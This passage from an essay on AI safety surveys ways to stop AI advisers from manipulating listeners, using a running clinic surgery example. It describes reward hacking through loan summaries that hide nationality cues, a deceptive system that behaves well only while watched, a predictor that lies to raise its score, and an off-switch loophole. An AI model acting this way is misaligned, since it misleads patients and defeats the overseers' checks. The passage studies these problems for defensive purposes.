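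The approval in the grid was calculated from how valuable each action was under the intended behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces this setting but replaces the exact approval with learned classifiers, to test whether the protection still holds when oversight is imperfect. The paper connects this to earlier findings about reward models, which are trained to stand in for human judgement. As a system optimises harder against a reward model, its true performance first improves and then gets worse. If the same happened with advice, the adviser would presumably end up with messages that the classifier scored highly but people would not approve.

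### The performance lost

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the true value of continuing optimally after each action. If the approval equals the value of letting a particular expert continue, MONA performs at least as well as that expert. How much performance MONA loses therefore depends on how much the overseer fails to foresee.

The researchers expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition, because ordinary training maximises total reward. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder until they understood it after the game. A human overseer would probably have given the move a low score, so MONA would have trained the program not to play it. An adviser trained this way could lose useful messages too, such as an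 unusual comparison that puzzles a medical reviewer but makes the choice clear to patients.

The experiments don't show how much performance this generally sacrifices. In the loan setting, the model lost only reward that the designers never wanted it to earn, and in the programming setting true performance improved. Another setting, where two systems bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't converge on the collusion that the researchers had expected. In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on systems of the time, since developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm. They recommended it for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

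### When approval depends on the listener

The loan setting also shows what goes wrong when approval comes from a listener's decision. In a variant of MONA, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate model, kept fixed during training, make the loan decision from each summary. They used that decision's score as the approval for the summary. Although the summary writer was still optimising a single step, it again learned to convey nationality through tone, which influenced the other model's decisions.

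The reader in this variant had never trained with the writer, so the two couldn't have developed a private code, and the reader was responding to favourable and unfavourable wording. A further test suggests that ordinary training also began with slanted wording that swayed ordinary readers, which was apparently easier to learn than a private code. Early in training, the slanted summaries worked nearly as well on an untrained reader as on the model itself. The model became better at decoding its own hints only later.

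An overseer who never sees the listener's decision can still try to predict it. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of giving approval by safety. In one of the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. This is restrictive, so the researchers expect that estimating how useful the action is, assuming the system carries on, will often work better. A more powerful predictor could allow more strategies but might also reward things the overseer doesn't understand. If a prediction market set the approval for loan summaries, for example, traders might spot the hidden nationality cues and bet on a high score, and the overseer would then reward the cues without knowing they were there.

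If the overseer predicts the listener's reaction when approving messages, outcomes influence the adviser's training again. Suppose the overseer is the clinic's sales manager, who approves the survival frame because it sells operations. MONA then produces the same adviser that training on the fee would have produced. With a well-meaning overseer who can tell number-readers from word-readers, MONA produces the helpful adviser, whose decision quality is 87.5 per cent. If the overseer can't tell the groups apart, the best choice is prose for everyone, which gives 82.5 per cent, compared with 75 for the table and 70 for either frame.

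These advisers differ from one that chooses messages by its own forecasts. Suppose an adviser can predict that an odd turn of phrase will push patients towards surgery, but the overseer doesn't foresee this. The overseer won't reward the phrase for that effect, so training gives the adviser no reason to use it. The aims behind the messages are limited to effects that the overseer can predict and would endorse. This substantially protects against a system that predicts people much better than other people can, but not against an overseer who wants to steer the patient.

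An overseer who wants an outcome-blind adviser has to judge only whether a message is admissible, without considering what patients will do. This may be hard in practice, because even judging whether a message is clear involves considering a reader, and a conscientious reviewer will tend to picture one.

### Overseers who react like listeners

Messages that persuade overseers may also persuade listeners. In the lung cancer experiment described at the start, physicians, like patients, found surgery more attractive under the survival frame. A physician who reviews summaries for completeness could unknowingly give slightly higher marks to those that use the survival frame, because they make surgery sound better. Over thousands of reviews, training would reinforce the frame, and the adviser would then use it with patients without needing to forecast their reactions. An adviser that meets the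 formal condition for outcome-blindness could therefore still send messages that training has selected for persuasiveness.

More of the influence carries over when the reviewer and the listener are alike. A reviewer who isn't ill has less reason to respond to a message that plays on fear of dying, and training on the reviewer's scores can't teach the adviser about one patient's private worries. But a confident tone or fluent prose could sway both the reviewer and the patient. Choosing reviewers unlike the listeners should therefore help, though they may be worse at judging what listeners need to know.

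Using an AI system as the overseer doesn't avoid the problem, because the reader influenced by tone in the loan experiment was a language model. Showing human reviewers several versions side by side might make a slant easier to notice, but it may not cancel the effect, as with the survival and mortality figures. The adviser could also explain to the overseer why its message is a good one, but the overseer would then have to resist persuasion in the explanation as well as in the message. Farquhar and colleagues allow for such explanations but warn that they can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

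### Judges from a different possible future

A stricter approach is to use a judge from a situation in which the adviser never sent the message. If a patient reads the survival-framed summary, has surgery and sincerely approves of both a year later, that approval proves little, because the message helped to form it. Under the stricter approach, a version of the same patient who had read the table instead would judge how things went for the version who read the survival frame. Making the survival-frame patient easier to please would not improve that verdict. This applies the idea behind decoupled approval to whole futures instead of single outputs.

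However, the judge may have been manipulated in their own future. A possible answer is to average over many futures, each following a different message that would have looked equally acceptable in advance. Subtle manipulation normally requires someone to choose a message for its effect, so it should be rare among messages that nobody chose in this way. If a patient reaches a conclusion after one message but hardly ever after the alternatives, that is suspicious, even if nobody can find anything wrong with the message. In the clinic example, 70 per cent of patients choose surgery after the survival frame, while the average over the four summaries is 50 per cent, and this difference shows the influence even if nobody can explain how framing works.

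The answer depends on which messages go into the average. With the table, the prose and two survival-framed summaries, the average rises to 60 per cent, so whoever draws up the list partly decides what counts as uninfluenced. An unusual result can also have a good cause. If only one explanation in twenty gets a difficult point across, the patients who understand it will look manipulated. If most of the alternatives leave patients confused or frightened, the average patient is a poor judge. Giving more weight to conditions in which people normally think well would help, but someone would have to decide what those conditions are.

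Nobody can interview people from futures that never happened, so an AI system would have to predict their judgements and report them honestly. A system that can do this has the knowledge an adviser needs to steer the listener. It is also unclear whether a system could answer such hypothetical questions reliably. A clinic could approximate the method by giving different summaries to randomly chosen groups of patients and asking each group to judge the summary another group received. But the judges would still have to read that summary, and their preferences might differ from those of the patients who received it.

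## Scoring a message as if the listener did not react to it

A developer who can't find a judge the message won't influence can instead train the adviser by scoring each message as if the patient had not reacted to it. The patient still reads the message and reacts, but pushing the patient towards surgery doesn't raise the adviser's score. The proposals for doing this differ mainly in how they work out what would have happened without the reaction. One hides a few messages so that nobody can react to them. Others use a causal model to calculate the answer.

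### Predictions that change what they predict

A system that only makes predictions is less safe than it looks, even though it is scored only on being right, because people read its predictions and act on them. A prediction can be self-fulfilling, as in an example from the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*. A system predicts that a company's share price will fall to zero, investors and customers lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. Predictions can also defeat themselves. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, recalls the prophet Jonah, whose prediction that Nineveh would be destroyed led its people to repent, which saved the city.

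*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives patients extra care if a system predicts that their risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. If the system predicts 90 per cent, these patients get the extra care and the prediction turns out badly wrong. The most accurate prediction it can make is 70 per cent, which is just too low to trigger the care, so nine in ten of these patients die.

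This system has an incentive to influence treatment, though nobody asked it to, because its score depends on what happens after the staff read its prediction. Hudson adds that the usual measures of accuracy give higher expected scores when outcomes are less uncertain, so a capable predictor can also raise its expected score by making the world more predictable, whether or not that benefits anyone.

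### Hiding the answer before scoring it

Stuart Armstrong's remedy is to make an oracle, which is an AI system that only answers questions, act as if nobody will ever read its answer. Never reading the answers would remove the incentive to influence readers, but it would also make the oracle useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, get around this by hiding only a few answers and scoring only those. They call the result a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

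1. The oracle gives an answer *o* to a question about some quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year.
2. A random process decides, with a small probability, to hide the answer. This event is an erasure, written *E*.
3. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits until the true value of *F* is known and scores the answer against it.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

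The reward is

*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *I*_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score to an answer equal to the expected value of *F*. A common choice is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². If *F* has mean μ and variance σ² during erasures, the expected score of a hidden answer is then

−σ² − (μ − *o*)²

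For an ordinary oracle, both μ and σ² may depend on *o*, because people read *o* and act on it. The oracle could then raise its score by finding an answer that makes *F* more predictable. During an erasure, nobody has read *o*, so *o* can't affect either number. The oracle then does best by answering μ, the value it expects *F* to have if nobody sees the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, numbered 1 to 26. If the oracle's prediction stayed hidden, company *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. If people saw it, the profit was 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 with the prediction hidden therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when people saw a prediction of 6. A small neural network learned to predict, with almost no error, the profits made when predictions stayed hidden. Its error on published predictions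 never reached zero, because the resulting profit was always 30 per cent above the prediction.

An oracle scored on its published predictions could do better by that measure. If it predicted 10.5 for the same company, the profit would be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, as predicted. The prediction itself would also have raised the company's profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle gets no reward for finding that number, so it is less accurate when people read its answers.

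### Advice from a world without advice

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes factual oracles, which predict what will happen in the real world, from counterfactual ones. The main objection to a counterfactual oracle is that its answers describe a situation in which nobody received advice. A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* points out that once people read the answers, they are no longer in the situation the oracle trained on, and the answers can be arbitrarily wrong. The hope is that the error stays small because the oracle does not select self-confirming predictions.

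Sometimes people need a prediction of what would happen without the advice. Suppose an intensive care unit gives no extra care whenever the prediction is hidden. The oracle then predicts a 90 per cent risk of death, the staff respond with extra care, and only 20 per cent of the patients die. The prediction is far from the actual death rate, but it was what the staff needed. If the unit instead gave everyone extra care during erasures, the oracle would predict 20 per cent, the staff would see no need for extra care, and 90 per cent would die. The usefulness of the answer therefore depends on what people do when they can't see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn that asking whether a treatment will work produces useful information only if somebody actually tests the treatment after an erasure.

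People also need to avoid asking a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden. The first oracle might predict this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. A clinic with several advisory systems would have to hide all their answers at once.

A clinic could turn writing a treatment summary into a prediction task by having the adviser predict what a physician would write. In a random 1 per cent of cases, the clinic would hide the adviser's summary, have a physician write one independently, and score the adviser on how closely the two match. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* discusses such an arrangement under the name "counterfactual oversight". The adviser can't tell beforehand which cases will be scored, so it has the same incentive to match the physician in all of them. The patient's reaction doesn't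 affect the score, but an adviser trained this way will reproduce the physician's own slant.

This also requires many patients. At 1 per cent, 10,000 patients would provide only 100 scored summaries, and for each of these the patient has to rely on the physician alone. One participant in the discussion worries that the many unscored cases could mislead the adviser if training recorded each as a reward of zero. Others suggest skipping those cases in training and starting with an adviser that has already learned from prepared examples. The adviser might also send a harmful message by accident, because the design removes the reward for manipulative messages but doesn't block them. A participant who defends the design thinks the adviser is extremely unlikely to find a manipulative message at random. Messages that are merely slanted are much easier to find that way.

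Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. This design scores answers after people have read them. The clinic's adviser already works much like this, choosing among four true summaries, and the short list doesn't stop it from choosing the survival frame. They acknowledge the problem, warning that the worst questions for such an oracle are those where naming an unlikely possibility can make it likely.

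### Ignoring one channel

A counterfactual oracle needs real occasions when nobody gets its advice. Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah proposed a rule that instead uses calculation to separate a message from its effect. A system following the rule maximises some quantity while ignoring any influence it has through a chosen channel.

Let *A* be the system's action, *B* the channel to ignore, *C* the outcome and *U*(*C*) its value. Let *d* be the system's current habit, meaning the probability that it gives to each action, and let *d*′ be an alternative habit. The rule scores the alternative as

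*v*_d(*d*′) = E[*U*(*C*)]

where the calculation draws *A* from *d* and *A*′ from *d*′, then *B* from P(*B* | do(*A*)), and finally *C* from P(*C* | do(*A*′), do(*B*)). The notation do(*A*) means that the calculation sets *A* to a value, as an experimenter would, without treating that value as evidence about anything that came before. A habit *d* satisfies the rule if no alternative scores higher than *d* does itself.

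For the clinic, *B* could be the patient's choice. The calculation draws one summary from the adviser's usual practice and predicts the choice from it. It then draws a separate summary, which affects everything else, such as how long the patient spends reading. A summary can't improve its own score by changing the patient's choice, because another summary has already determined that choice. Decoupled approval also uses independent draws, but it draws real outputs and protects the overseer's feedback.

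The resulting scores can be far from the real ones. Suppose a system picks 0 or 1, an opponent sees the pick and copies it, and the system earns a point if the two differ. Its real score is always zero. If the system ignores its influence on the opponent, the calculation compares its pick with a copy of a separate pick. The only strategy that satisfies the rule is to choose 0 and 1 equally often, which gives a calculated score of one half. An adviser could likewise score well in the calculation while its real patients do badly.

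The rule can also make a system disregard useful evidence. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two products people will want, and the system sees the result before it makes one of them. It should use the result to decide which to make. But the calculation draws people's wishes independently of the observed toss, so the system makes whichever product is worth more on average. A developer would like the adviser to respond to signs of what a patient is going to choose without trying to change the choice. Taylor and Olah's rule keeps the adviser from trying to change the choice, but also makes it ignore those signs.

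*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests a simpler version that predicts *B* from a separate, fixed set of action probabilities that the system doesn't optimise. A commenter on the post objects that these predictions may have little to do with what the system does. If people would never switch off a system that acts at random, a system that assumes random actions will predict with confidence that nobody is about to switch it off, and it won't check.

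Another comment describes a loophole in which the system buys a lottery ticket and arranges for someone to press the off switch if the ticket loses. Assuming that the switch is unpressed then implies that the ticket won, so the system can make its prospects look excellent without improving them. The loophole depends on treating the switch's position as evidence about the lottery. Taylor and Olah set the position with do(*B*), which blocks that inference.

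### Assuming that nobody can be influenced

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes cutting every channel that runs through another agent, rather than picking out one. LCDT, where the L stands for "lonely", makes one change to causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best causal consequences. Before the system compares its actions, it finds every path in its causal model of the world from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions, and cuts the last link in each path. It then fills in those decisions by averaging over what it might have been expected to do, so that they no longer depend on what it actually does.

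The proposal is meant to prevent deception, especially by a system that behaves well under supervision and badly afterwards. In one of its test problems, the system can't tell whether an overseer is watching. Misbehaving earns 1 point and ends the game if there is an overseer, and earns 4 points if there isn't. An ordinary planner has a reason to behave well for a while in the hope of a chance to earn the 4 points. An LCDT system assumes that its behaviour can't affect the overseer, so it has no reason to wait and misbehaves at once. This early misbehaviour is useful because developers can see the problem during training and correct it.

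An LCDT adviser working for the clinic would treat the patient's choice as settled. If it averaged evenly over the four summaries, it would predict that half of the patients will have surgery, whichever summary it sends. It would therefore have no reason to prefer the survival frame, the table or the prose. According to the proposal, this limitation is so broad that an LCDT system "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it". According to a comment on the post, if a person supplies the reward, the system would rate a random policy as highly as any other, so it would stop responding to its reward.

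The reply is to use LCDT for imitation. The system would be scored on how closely its answer matches what some trusted person or group would say. That score does not depend on any other agent's reaction to the answer, so the system can still tell good answers from bad ones. This resembles having the clinic's adviser predict a physician's summary, and it depends just as heavily on whom the system imitates. LCDT does not prevent the system from faithfully imitating a manipulator.

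Critics in the comments doubt that the system's model of the world would be consistent even then. One gives the example of a system that can burn a person's kite. The system would calculate that the kite almost certainly no longer exists, but also that the person is probably still flying it, because it has to hold the person's behaviour fixed. Almost anything a system does changes what somebody can do next, so a system that fully applies the assumption may have to conclude that it can't affect anything. A defender accepts the inconsistency because it arises only when the system chooses an action and doesn't interfere with how it learns about the world.

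The same critic points out that an LCDT system would accept any amount of harm to other people in return for a tiny gain that doesn't depend on their reactions. An adviser given a small reward for brevity, for example, would send the shortest message, however badly patients understood it. The protection also depends on the system recognising the patient as an agent. If its model represents the patient as a collection of mechanisms, none of which counts as an agent, there are no links to cut.

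### Removing one path from the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the most general version of this approach. A developer decides which parts of the world the system must not use as a means to its goal, and the system still considers its effects on everything else.

They begin with a causal diagram, whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. The control incentives described earlier appear as chains of arrows from the system's action, through some variable, to the utility the system maximises. The clinic's adviser also affects whether the patient's tea gets cold, but no arrow runs from the tea to the fee, so the adviser has no incentive to control the tea.

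Farquhar and colleagues call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to say what values it should have and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are their typical example. To reward the right beliefs, a developer would first have to specify which ones are right, and that may not be the developer's place. There can also be institutional reasons to leave a variable out of the score. A judge's job may be to apply the law as it stands regardless of the political consequences, even though those consequences matter. Similarly, a clinic could decide that its adviser should inform patients and leave the choice to them.

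Write *Z* for the delicate variables, such as the patient's beliefs and choice. Let *a* be the action under consideration and *ā* a default action. *Z*_ā is the value that *Z* would have taken under the default. Let π stand for the system's later actions and ε for everything left to chance. Ordinary training scores an action by

*U*_{π, a}(ε)

which includes its effect through *Z*. A path-specific objective uses

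*U*_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε)

The system gets credit for what *a* does to the rest of the world, but the calculation replaces the listener's actual state with the state the default action would have produced. The formal definition also subtracts the utility of the default action so that the score measures an effect. This amount is the same for every *a*, so it does not change which action scores highest.

The replacement removes every arrow from the action to the delicate variables *Z*, so no path leads from the action through *Z* to the utility. A system that maximises this score therefore has no control incentive over *Z*. It may still affect *Z*, and unlike a system penalised for changing people, it has no reason to avoid telling patients something surprising.

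In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant recommends replacing erasures with much the same calculation. The oracle would maximise the direct effect of its prediction, with an empty prediction as the default. This amounts to asking what the world would be like if the oracle had said nothing. The method avoids withholding answers from real people, but it requires a model of the world in which they received no answer.

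### What would have happened otherwise

The default determines the assumption about the listener used in the calculation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of choosing the default and consider a trusted policy the most principled.

| Default | How the calculation fills in the listener's state | What it could mean for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | Simulates what would happen if a trusted policy were in charge | Every patient gets the standard table |
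| Natural change | Applies a rule for how the state usually develops | Patients grow a little more anxious while they wait |
| Fixed state | Keeps the state as it was at the start | Patients lean the way they did before reading |

Using a trusted policy requires a good simulation of how people would have responded to it. Using a rule for natural change requires knowing how people's views develop when nobody interferes, and using a fixed state makes sense only if those views would change little. In all three cases, the control incentive returns if the filled-in state depends, even indirectly, on the action being scored.

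Several earlier methods can be described by the default they choose. Decoupled approval uses the system's own current policy as the default. Taylor and Olah's rule does something similar for one-step decisions. Context swapping, which moved the simulated news recommenders between groups of users, is a rough version of the same approach that lets the groups diverge.

The default can also affect the advice. Suppose the clinic's adviser can attach a page on preparing for an operation. The page is worth 1 to a patient who goes on to have surgery, but reading it is a burden of 0.6 for every patient. If the default is the table, half of the patients are expected to have surgery, so the page's net value is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and the adviser leaves it out. If the default is the survival-framed summary, 70 per cent are expected to have surgery, so the net value is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and the adviser includes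 it. The adviser gets no credit in either case if the page itself persuades someone to have the operation.

This adviser ignores the patient's predicted reaction to the message it is considering, but it uses the predicted reaction to the default. Changing that forecast can change the message it chooses, so it isn't strictly outcome-blind. With a fixed state, the adviser is strictly outcome-blind because it takes the patient's present leaning as given and needs no such forecast.

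### The ice-cream path and the news recommender

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a small game in which a system tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The system can clear the way by pushing the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself.

An ordinary system pushes the person and takes the short way for a reward of 10. A path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate, so the calculation holds it fixed at "on the path". In that calculation, pushing the person does not open the short way, so the system goes the long way for a reward of 1. If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the calculation starts from that position and the system takes the short way. Unlike the system with the coin, this system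 responds to what it observes.

The researchers also made the system act at random 10 per cent of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took advantage of the open path. They judged the outcomes by a separate measure, hidden from the system, that included a penalty of 11 for pushing. By that measure, the ordinary system scored −1, the path-specific system 1, and the path-specific system with accidents 0.9. Similarly, an adviser built this way would have no reason to frighten a patient, but it might do so by accident and then choose its next message to suit a frightened patient.

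Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had used to study hidden incentives. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to build loyalty by serving people well. The recommenders still learned from clicks, but the outer loop that copies the best performers now ranked them by how well they would have done if users' interests had followed the default.

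Across 100 runs with different random starting points, all three kinds of default reduced the drift in users' interests. The trusted policy, which here recommended topics at random, did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy remained about the same, user loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Context swapping reduced the drift at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually improved accuracy and produced more drift.

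Some drift remained under the path-specific objective, and even recommenders that chose topics at random caused some. Drift is built into the simulation, so no recommender can avoid it entirely, and an accurate one adds to it by showing users the same topics more often. Removing the incentive is enough only if the listener's state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence does not harm it.

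The 2022 result came from small networks and simulated users, so it mainly shows that the calculation can be done and doesn't have to ruin performance. It also suggests that a company choosing between versions of a chatbot could try ranking them by how users would have rated them with the tastes they had before the trial began. The company would need a decent model of those tastes, but it wouldn't have to retrain anything.

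The calculation is much harder to get right for real people. The researchers note that, apart from effects within a single time step, no experiment can establish these path-specific effects without further assumptions. A clinic can't give a patient one summary and then observe how the rest of the conversation would have gone if the patient's beliefs had developed as they would have under a different summary. It needs a simulation, or assumptions strong enough to replace one. Somebody also has to draw the diagram, measure beliefs well enough to include them, and decide which variables are delicate, which is an ethical decision that can't be derived from the mathematics.

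### Four summaries with the same score

In the patient example, what the clinic's adviser earns depends entirely on the patient's choice. If a path-specific objective treats that choice as delicate and uses the table as the default, the calculation assumes that patients choose as they would after reading the table, whichever summary the adviser is considering. The same applies to the helpful adviser, whose score is the share of patients who choose correctly.

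| Summary | Choosing surgery | Choosing rightly | Surgery, choice held fixed | Right choices, choice held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Plain prose | 50% | 82.5% | 50% | 75% |
| Survival-framed | 70% | 70% | 50% | 75% |
| Death-framed | 30% | 70% | 50% | 75% |

All four summaries tie, so the clinic's adviser no longer has a reason to use the survival frame, and the helpful adviser no longer has a reason to prefer prose to a misleading frame. A different default would change the numbers in the last two columns, but the summaries would still tie.

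The messages tie whatever the figures are. If the utility depends on the message only through the listener's state, it has the form *u*(*Z*). Replacing *Z* with *Z*_ā gives *u*(*Z*_ā), which doesn't depend on the message, so the adviser has no basis for preferring one message to another. An LCDT adviser reaches the same tie by assuming that it can't influence the patient. Taylor and Olah's rule also leads to a tie if the channel to ignore is the patient's choice.

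A tie is not safe in itself, because something still determines which summary the adviser sends. If nothing in the score does, it may be a habit learned from people's writing or a trace of earlier training on patients' choices. If that habit favours the survival frame, training with tied scores would not correct it. Even a tiny penalty for length, such as one thousandth of a point per word, would break the tie and make the adviser send the shortest summary to everyone.

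The developer therefore has to supply a separate standard for a good message. Let *q*(*m*) be the quality of message *m*, judged by its content, and let the full score be *u*(*Z*) + *q*(*m*). With the listener's state held at *Z*_ā, the first term is the same for every message, so the adviser chooses the message with the highest *q*. Suppose a reviewer scores each summary on whether it gives the chances of both living and dying for each option. The table and the prose score 1, and the framed summaries score 0.5. The adviser then chooses neither framed summary, whatever the clinic earns from operations. The table and the prose still tie, even though more patients choose correctly after reading the prose.

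All of the guidance now comes from the standard *q*, and causal diagrams don't help in writing it. If a clinic gave high marks for a "reassuring" tone, its adviser would go back to the survival frame without ever forecasting a patient's choice. The standard must also leave out the listener's reaction, for the same reason the overseer did. If the clinic measured quality by testing summaries on patients and counting how many chose surgery, it would put the deleted path back into the score through *q*.

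### Honest predictions through competition

Hudson's joint scoring rules leave the listener's reaction in place but remove the predictor's incentive to influence it. They apply when a person has to choose between options and asks for a prediction about each one, such as the chance of a good outcome with surgery and with waiting. Asking about each option separately avoids the problem in intensive care, where the prediction changed the treatment it was supposed to take into account. But only one option happens, so only that prediction can be scored, and the predictor may give false predictions about the others to get the person to choose whichever option is easiest to predict.

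Hudson illustrates this with numbers from earlier work. Suppose surgery gives a good outcome 50 per cent of the time and waiting 25 per cent, and the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports both figures honestly, the person chooses surgery and the expected score is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If it claims that surgery works only 20 per cent of the time but is honest about waiting, the person waits and the expected score is 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75, or about −0.56. The lie raises the expected score because waiting has a worse but more predictable outcome. An earlier impossibility theorem shows that no scoring rule of the usual symmetric kind removes this incentive for a single predictor if the person always takes the option that looks best.

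With several predictors, Hudson scores each one by how much better it does than the others. For *n* predictors, predictor *i* receives

*S*ᵢ = *s*(*p*ᵢ) − (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ *s*(*p*ⱼ)

Here *s* is an ordinary proper scoring rule applied to the option the person chose, and the sum runs over the other predictors. The predictors' scores add up to zero. Moving the person to a more predictable option raises every predictor's ordinary score equally, so none of them gains from it.

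Suppose one of two predictors repeats the lie about surgery and the other is honest. Hudson has the person go by the most favourable prediction for each option, so surgery still looks like a 50 per cent chance and the person chooses it. The lying predictor's ordinary score is now 0.5 log 0.2 + 0.5 log 0.8, or about −0.92, against −0.69 for its rival, so it loses about 0.22 by lying. Hudson proves that when the predictors share the same information, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing its report alone. He also proves that in every equilibrium the person gets the option they would have preferred had they known the truth. In the intensive care unit, the predictors would report a 90 per cent risk without extra care and 20 per cent with it, and the staff would provide the care.

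In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, models trained without competition became more accurate about whichever action the simulated person took, because they influenced the choice. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the person's results stopped improving. Competition between predictions prevented this. It could also train a model to stop influencing the choice after it had learned to do so. When the two competing predictions came from slightly different versions of the same model, this worked faster than removing the reward for influence. The proofs assume that all predictors have the same information, which may not be true of real ones, although the slight differences in the experiment did no harm.

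Such predictions have a clear advantage for a patient over those of a counterfactual oracle, because they describe what will happen if the patient reads them and then chooses surgery or chooses to wait. But Hudson's model treats the person as having fixed preferences over the probabilities of outcomes, so a 90 per cent chance of living and a 10 per cent chance of dying are the same report and earn the same score. The patients, students and physicians who chose between surgery and radiation responded differently to the two wordings. Competition can make both predictors report the right probability, but the clinic still needs a rule for how to word it.

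## Choosing at random among acceptable messages

When several correct messages score equally well, something still has to decide which one the patient reads. The developer can leave that to chance:

1. The developer fixes the standards that a message must meet, judged by its content alone.
2. The developer, or a system other than the adviser, lists the messages that meet them.
3. A chance device that the adviser can neither predict nor control draws one message from the list.
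4. The adviser sends it, with no second draw.

If the adviser chooses among the *N* messages on the list with equal probability, then π(*m* | *x*, *r*) = 1/*N* for every forecast *r*. The adviser therefore meets the condition for outcome-blindness exactly.

A fixed rule such as "always send the table" would also meet the condition. But someone has to pick the rule, and a clinic could decide to always use the survival frame because it persuades more patients to have surgery. A lottery removes that choice, but someone still has to decide which messages go on the list.

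In the patient example, each of the four summaries goes to a quarter of the patients, and half of all patients choose surgery. Number-readers make the right choice 80 per cent of the time and word-readers 68.75 per cent, for an overall rate of 74.4 per cent. About 26 per cent of the patients who need surgery decline it, and about 26 per cent of those who should wait have it. With the clinic's adviser, those figures were 10 and 50 per cent.

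A message chosen at random can still harm the patient who receives it. After the survival frame, 70 per cent of patients choose surgery, compared with 30 per cent after the death frame, so at least two patients in five would decide differently depending on which frame they received. Among patients who need surgery, 90 per cent have it after the survival frame and 50 per cent after the death frame. A patient who turns down a necessary operation after receiving the death frame is as badly off as if someone had intended that result.

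### A walk without a destination

Stuart Armstrong's essay *The limits of corrigibility* gives a non-medical example of the same problem. An ageing billionaire is dividing his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can change the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top, even though every photograph is genuine.

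Armstrong doubts that a list of forbidden techniques can solve this, because a capable enough system could get the billionaire to the same decision by gentler means. He has modest hopes for several partial remedies, including training a system to have no motive to manipulate in certain ways, and writes that at best they can turn manipulation into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process". The phrase also describes well what a lottery can achieve, though he wasn't writing about lotteries.

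Suppose a listener receives 100 messages, and each one moves their opinion by one point in one direction or the other. If the adviser chooses every message to push the same way, the opinion moves 100 points. If the adviser instead picks each message at random, with both directions equally likely and each pick independent, the average net movement is zero. The opinion still moves, typically ending √100, or 10, points from where it started, but nobody can plan where it will end up.

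Armstrong himself suggests that the valet show a representative cross-section of the photographs, which is safer than a plain lottery when the listener sees only a few items. If half the pictures of a nephew are flattering and the valet draws four at random from a large album, there is a one in eight chance that all four will be flattering or all four unflattering. Drawing two at random from each group avoids this, but the valet first has to sort the pictures, and the sorting can itself be slanted.

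### How much a choice can do

Information theory can measure, in bits, how much selection an adviser can apply. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking one of *N* messages carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so choosing among four summaries carries at most 2 bits and choosing among a thousand carries at most about 10. If a fair lottery picks the message, the adviser applies no selection. Bits measure only how selective the choice is, so even a single bit can matter a great deal if the two messages lead to very different decisions.

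A system that writes its own messages usually has no complete list to choose from. It can use the best-of-*n* method instead, sending whichever of *n* drafts it likes best. This is weaker than choosing from everything the model could write, since the system's favourite may not be among the *n*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out how far it moves the system away from a single random draw. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and prove that it is at most

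log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The limit is 1.57 nats, or 2.3 bits, for *n* = 12 and about 3 bits for *n* = 20.

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula does not give the exact value, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with only two equally likely replies. After *n* draws, the worse reply is selected only if it came up every time, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The shift can never exceed 1 bit, the value for always sending the better reply, but the formula keeps growing with *n*. They also show that the selected reply beats a fresh random one at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, which is 92 per cent for 12 candidates.

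### Limiting the harm with a quantilizer

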